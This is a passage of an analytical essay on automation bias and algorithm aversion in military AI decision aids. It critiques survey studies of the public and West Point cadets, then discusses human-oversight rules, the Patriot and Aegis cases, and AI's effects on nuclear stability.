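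Even if it were confirmed that reliance rises and then falls as knowledge of AI grows, that would not prove that learning about AI changes how people use it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice but not people's backgrounds, and people who program or follow AI news may differ from others in ways that the control variables miss.

### Why they surveyed the public

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable group to study, partly because AI is so new that officials have not had the decades of experience with it that would lead them to decide differently from the public. Comparable samples of officials would also be hard to recruit in nine countries, and differences between national elites could obscure the effect of AI background.

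These are good reasons for using the public to study general attitudes to AI. They are less convincing for aircraft identification, where Horowitz and Kahn assume that the public and military personnel would perform alike. Military personnel can train for the task, while the average respondent scored 53 percent on clear images with no time limit. People who can barely do a task have more reason to take advice on it, so trained operators might switch answers less often even if they trusted AI equally.

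## What the West Point test adds, and what follows for human oversight

In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did the aircraft task that Horowitz and Kahn had given the public in 2022. Cadets become Army officers, so their answers are a first check on whether the public is a fair stand-in for the military. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

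| | Cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Country | United States | Nine countries |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Mean AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Switching rate | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only AI advice in the easier rounds. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but the two groups rejected right advice about equally often. This went against Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's third hypothesis, that knowledge of AI would reduce both mistakes.

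They also estimated how often each group followed the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. These are about twice the figures in the table, mainly because they exclude the rounds in which the AI's advice was right, roughly half of all rounds. The estimate for cadets is fairly uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) because they made only 20 such mistakes in total.

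The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the aid was said to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds with a high-confidence aid and 4.6 percent with a low-confidence one, while the public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin do not explain why these rates are about half those in the table. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

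### Which rounds count as rejections

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say their analysis of right and wrong advice covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their totals look too large for that. As in the 2022 survey, the advice should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time, yet the totals are close to the number of rounds we would expect to have any AI advice. The cadets had 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so we would expect about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516. For the public, the expected number is 1,560 and the analysis includes 1,592.

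If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent, many of the "rejections" were not rejections. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", received the recommendation "friendly" and kept her answer would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

This could change the finding that the two groups were equally averse. Suppose the AI was right in half of the counted rounds, and first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds. The cadets would then have needed correcting in about 59 rounds and accepted the correction in 29, or about half. The public would have needed correcting in about 382 rounds and accepted it in 78, or about a fifth. The gap on wrong advice would also widen, with cadets giving up a right answer about 10 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent.

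These figures are very rough. First answers may have been more or less accurate under time pressure than in practice, and chance could easily have moved the cadets' 29 up or down by ten. But if the cadets were much better at the task, the AI had fewer of their mistakes to correct, so the same percentage of "rejections" would mean the cadets were more willing to accept corrections. If the analysis covers only contradictions, both groups rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. It remains unresolved which of these is true.

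The same problem affects another of their conclusions, that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. Anyone who kept a correct answer would be counted as rejecting the AI's advice each time the AI agreed with it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge two other limits of the measure. A respondent may keep her first answer because she is confident in it rather than because she distrusts the AI. The experiment also could not detect omission errors, because respondents could not revise an answer unless they received advice.

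### Did training make the difference?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that military education and exposure to AI can make officers harder to mislead, although they leave the causal mechanism to future research. They say West Point tries to teach "justified confidence", meaning that a cadet's expectations of a system should match its accuracy. The cadets' attitudes fit that aim. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and less likely to find it sinister, but they worried more about its dangers and, on balance, disagreed that it is more accurate than humans.

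After adjusting for practice scores, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's regression still finds the cadets' odds of following wrong advice about 60 percent lower. The practice score did not predict the mistake. These results are evidence against another explanation, that the cadets rejected bad advice because they were better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the wing shape is wrong could do that without any training in AI.

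That is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out an effect of skill, which five practice images measure only crudely. The regression's 870 rounds also seem to include many in which the wrong advice matched an answer that was already wrong, which can hide the effect. A weak identifier might be right half the time and give up 30 percent of her right answers when the AI contradicts them, so she switches from right to wrong in 15 percent of rounds with wrong advice. A strong identifier who is right 90 percent of the time and gives up only one right answer in six also switches in 15 percent. Skill would appear irrelevant, even though the strong identifier is only a little over half as likely to give up a right answer.

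Knowledge of AI is also a weak explanation, since AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets' average index of 0.41 is close to where reliance peaks on the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to the 2022 data. Their index differs slightly from the 2022 one, because it weights knowledge, familiarity and experience equally and counts science and engineering degrees as experience. With the old weights, the cadets would score about 0.39. The fitted curve predicts a switching rate of about 25 percent at the cadets' score and 24 percent at the public's 0.25, yet the cadets switched in only 14 percent of rounds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin instead place the cadets further along the curve, toward calibrated reliance. The raw 2022 averages fit that reading better than the fitted curve does, because they peak at an index of about 0.22.

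The two surveys also took place three years apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person probably understands AI little better than before. But they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. By their theory, a little more familiarity should make beginners rely on AI more, while a few years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have the opposite effect. It is hard to know whether a new public sample would rely on AI more or less than the original one did.

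The two groups also differ in nationality. If the nine countries contributed equally to the comparison group, it included only about 78 Americans. West Point also selects its students, so they may have been more careful or more stubborn before they arrived. A better test would compare new cadets with graduating ones, and both with American students surveyed in the same year. Better still, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to a course on how AI fails and give all the cadets the aircraft task afterward.

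### Why approving each decision is not enough

Even a skilled officer adds little by approving an AI's recommendations if she cannot tell which ones are wrong. Suppose an AI classifies 1,000 aircraft and gets 900 right, and an officer who is right 77 percent of the time judges each one independently. She will disagree with the AI on about 284 aircraft, and the AI will be right about 207 of them. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to 77 percent. If she always defers, accuracy stays at 90 percent and her approval changes nothing. If she corrects the AI on 40 of the 77 aircraft where only she is right, and wrongly rejects 20 good recommendations, the number classified correctly rises to 920. She will still miss the AI's other 23 mistakes because she makes them too.

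In the cadet study, respondents gave their own answer first and could check the picture. An officer who sees only a recommendation and a button has neither advantage. In some of the 2003 Patriot accidents, a human confirmed the attack on a misidentified target while the system was in a semi-automatic mode.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar air-defense system, to show how much the organization around the human matters. Operators of either system can identify aircraft by hand, let the software identify them, or let it fire at threats that meet preset criteria unless a human stops it. The Army made automatic operation the default, but the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying a radar contact, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft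 might be faulty, and advised getting as many air units as possible onto a contact that did not respond. If time was short, crews were to assume the contact was an enemy.

Both services nevertheless killed people by mistake. The comparison is good evidence that two organizations can use similar technology very differently, but there were too few accidents to establish which approach is safer. The Army and Navy also faced different threats, and a crew defending against ballistic missiles has very little time to check anything.

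Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend that users meet a standard of understanding before they operate a system, and suggest that users may need to requalify when it changes. Tesla instead sent drivers software updates with notes that they could ignore. The three researchers also want manufacturers to keep to consistent design principles and explain any departure from them. Boeing had long given pilots the final say, but it added software to the 737 Max that could act on the controls and did not explain the change well. Two crashes killed 346 people, even though the pilots were highly trained. The researchers also recommend that organizations regularly check that their rules still suit what their systems can do.

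The cadet study supports the first recommendation only indirectly, because the training was not randomly assigned. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also concede that good training may not help if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would make the same mistakes even if she had no automation bias.

### What governments now require

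The United States has used AI decision aids in its war against Iran, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not guarantee control, because AI reduces the time left to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

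The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the requirement more specific. Humans would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and log failures and near misses in a central repository.

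Those records could help measure automation bias outside the laboratory, but only if they also included the operator's own judgment before she saw the recommendation. Investigators could then separate good corrections from bad ones, which they could not do from a record of her final approval alone.

The draft also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. If officers, like the cadets, rely more on systems described as well tested, they will be most exposed to errors when that testing was poor.

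The main international text on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, a nonbinding statement launched by the United States in 2023 and endorsed by sixty countries. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use to understand what the systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. It does not include a test that these people must pass. A state could satisfy the clause by teaching officers to distrust AI in general, which would reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion. It would be better to give officers a test with both right and wrong recommendations and score how they handle each.

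### Experience and nuclear risk

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that over-reliance may decline as people gain experience with AI. Users first expect too much of a new technology. After accidents and disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and eventually their expectations match what it can do. He cites an example of too little trust from the American Civil War, when Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders were available.

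This order reverses the first two stages of the 2024 theory, which starts with distrust. Both can be true, since one describes a community's view of a technology over time and the other compares individuals. But a novice needs reassurance under the 2024 theory and a warning under the 2026 one.

Experience does not always teach caution. Horowitz has said that people find it harder to challenge an algorithm as it becomes more accurate, and in Tao's experiment four good recommendations were enough to make many participants follow a bad one. Experience probably helps most when it includes failures that users can see. A major update may also make old experience misleading, which is a good argument for requalifying operators.

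For nuclear weapons, Horowitz thinks a state's confidence in its second-strike capability matters more. This is the ability to retaliate with weapons that survive an enemy's attack. A state that is sure it has this ability can wait when a warning comes in and has little reason to automate its response. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more reason to risk automation. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to automate for this reason.

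AI could weaken that confidence by helping rivals track missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that it will do so soon, because an attacker would have to find and hit many moving launchers at almost the same time. Following submarines across an ocean would also take enormous numbers of sensors and much better batteries. But he acknowledges that faster technical progress would increase these risks.

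Horowitz offers this as a theory, because there is not yet enough evidence to test it. Russia is a difficult case for it. Few states have more nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, yet Russia has shown interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo and uncrewed bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which may make it depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means second-strike confidence is not enough to predict which states will take risks with AI.

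Horowitz proposes that states agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, although he expects the least secure states to be the most reluctant to sign. The Senate committee's draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch, but not for nuclear targeting. A human could still order a launch because of a false warning from AI. Petrov doubted his satellites because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. An officer who gets all her information through one AI system may have nothing to compare it with.

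Horowitz also proposes an agreement on accidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. States would share information about the systems they deploy and might notify each other when one malfunctions. This could be useful if officials think an AI weapon's accident deserves more retaliation than a human operator's, as in his experiment with Lin-Greenberg. But it is hard to prove to an adversary that a software failure was an accident, and governments may be unwilling to share details that would help a rival improve its weapons.
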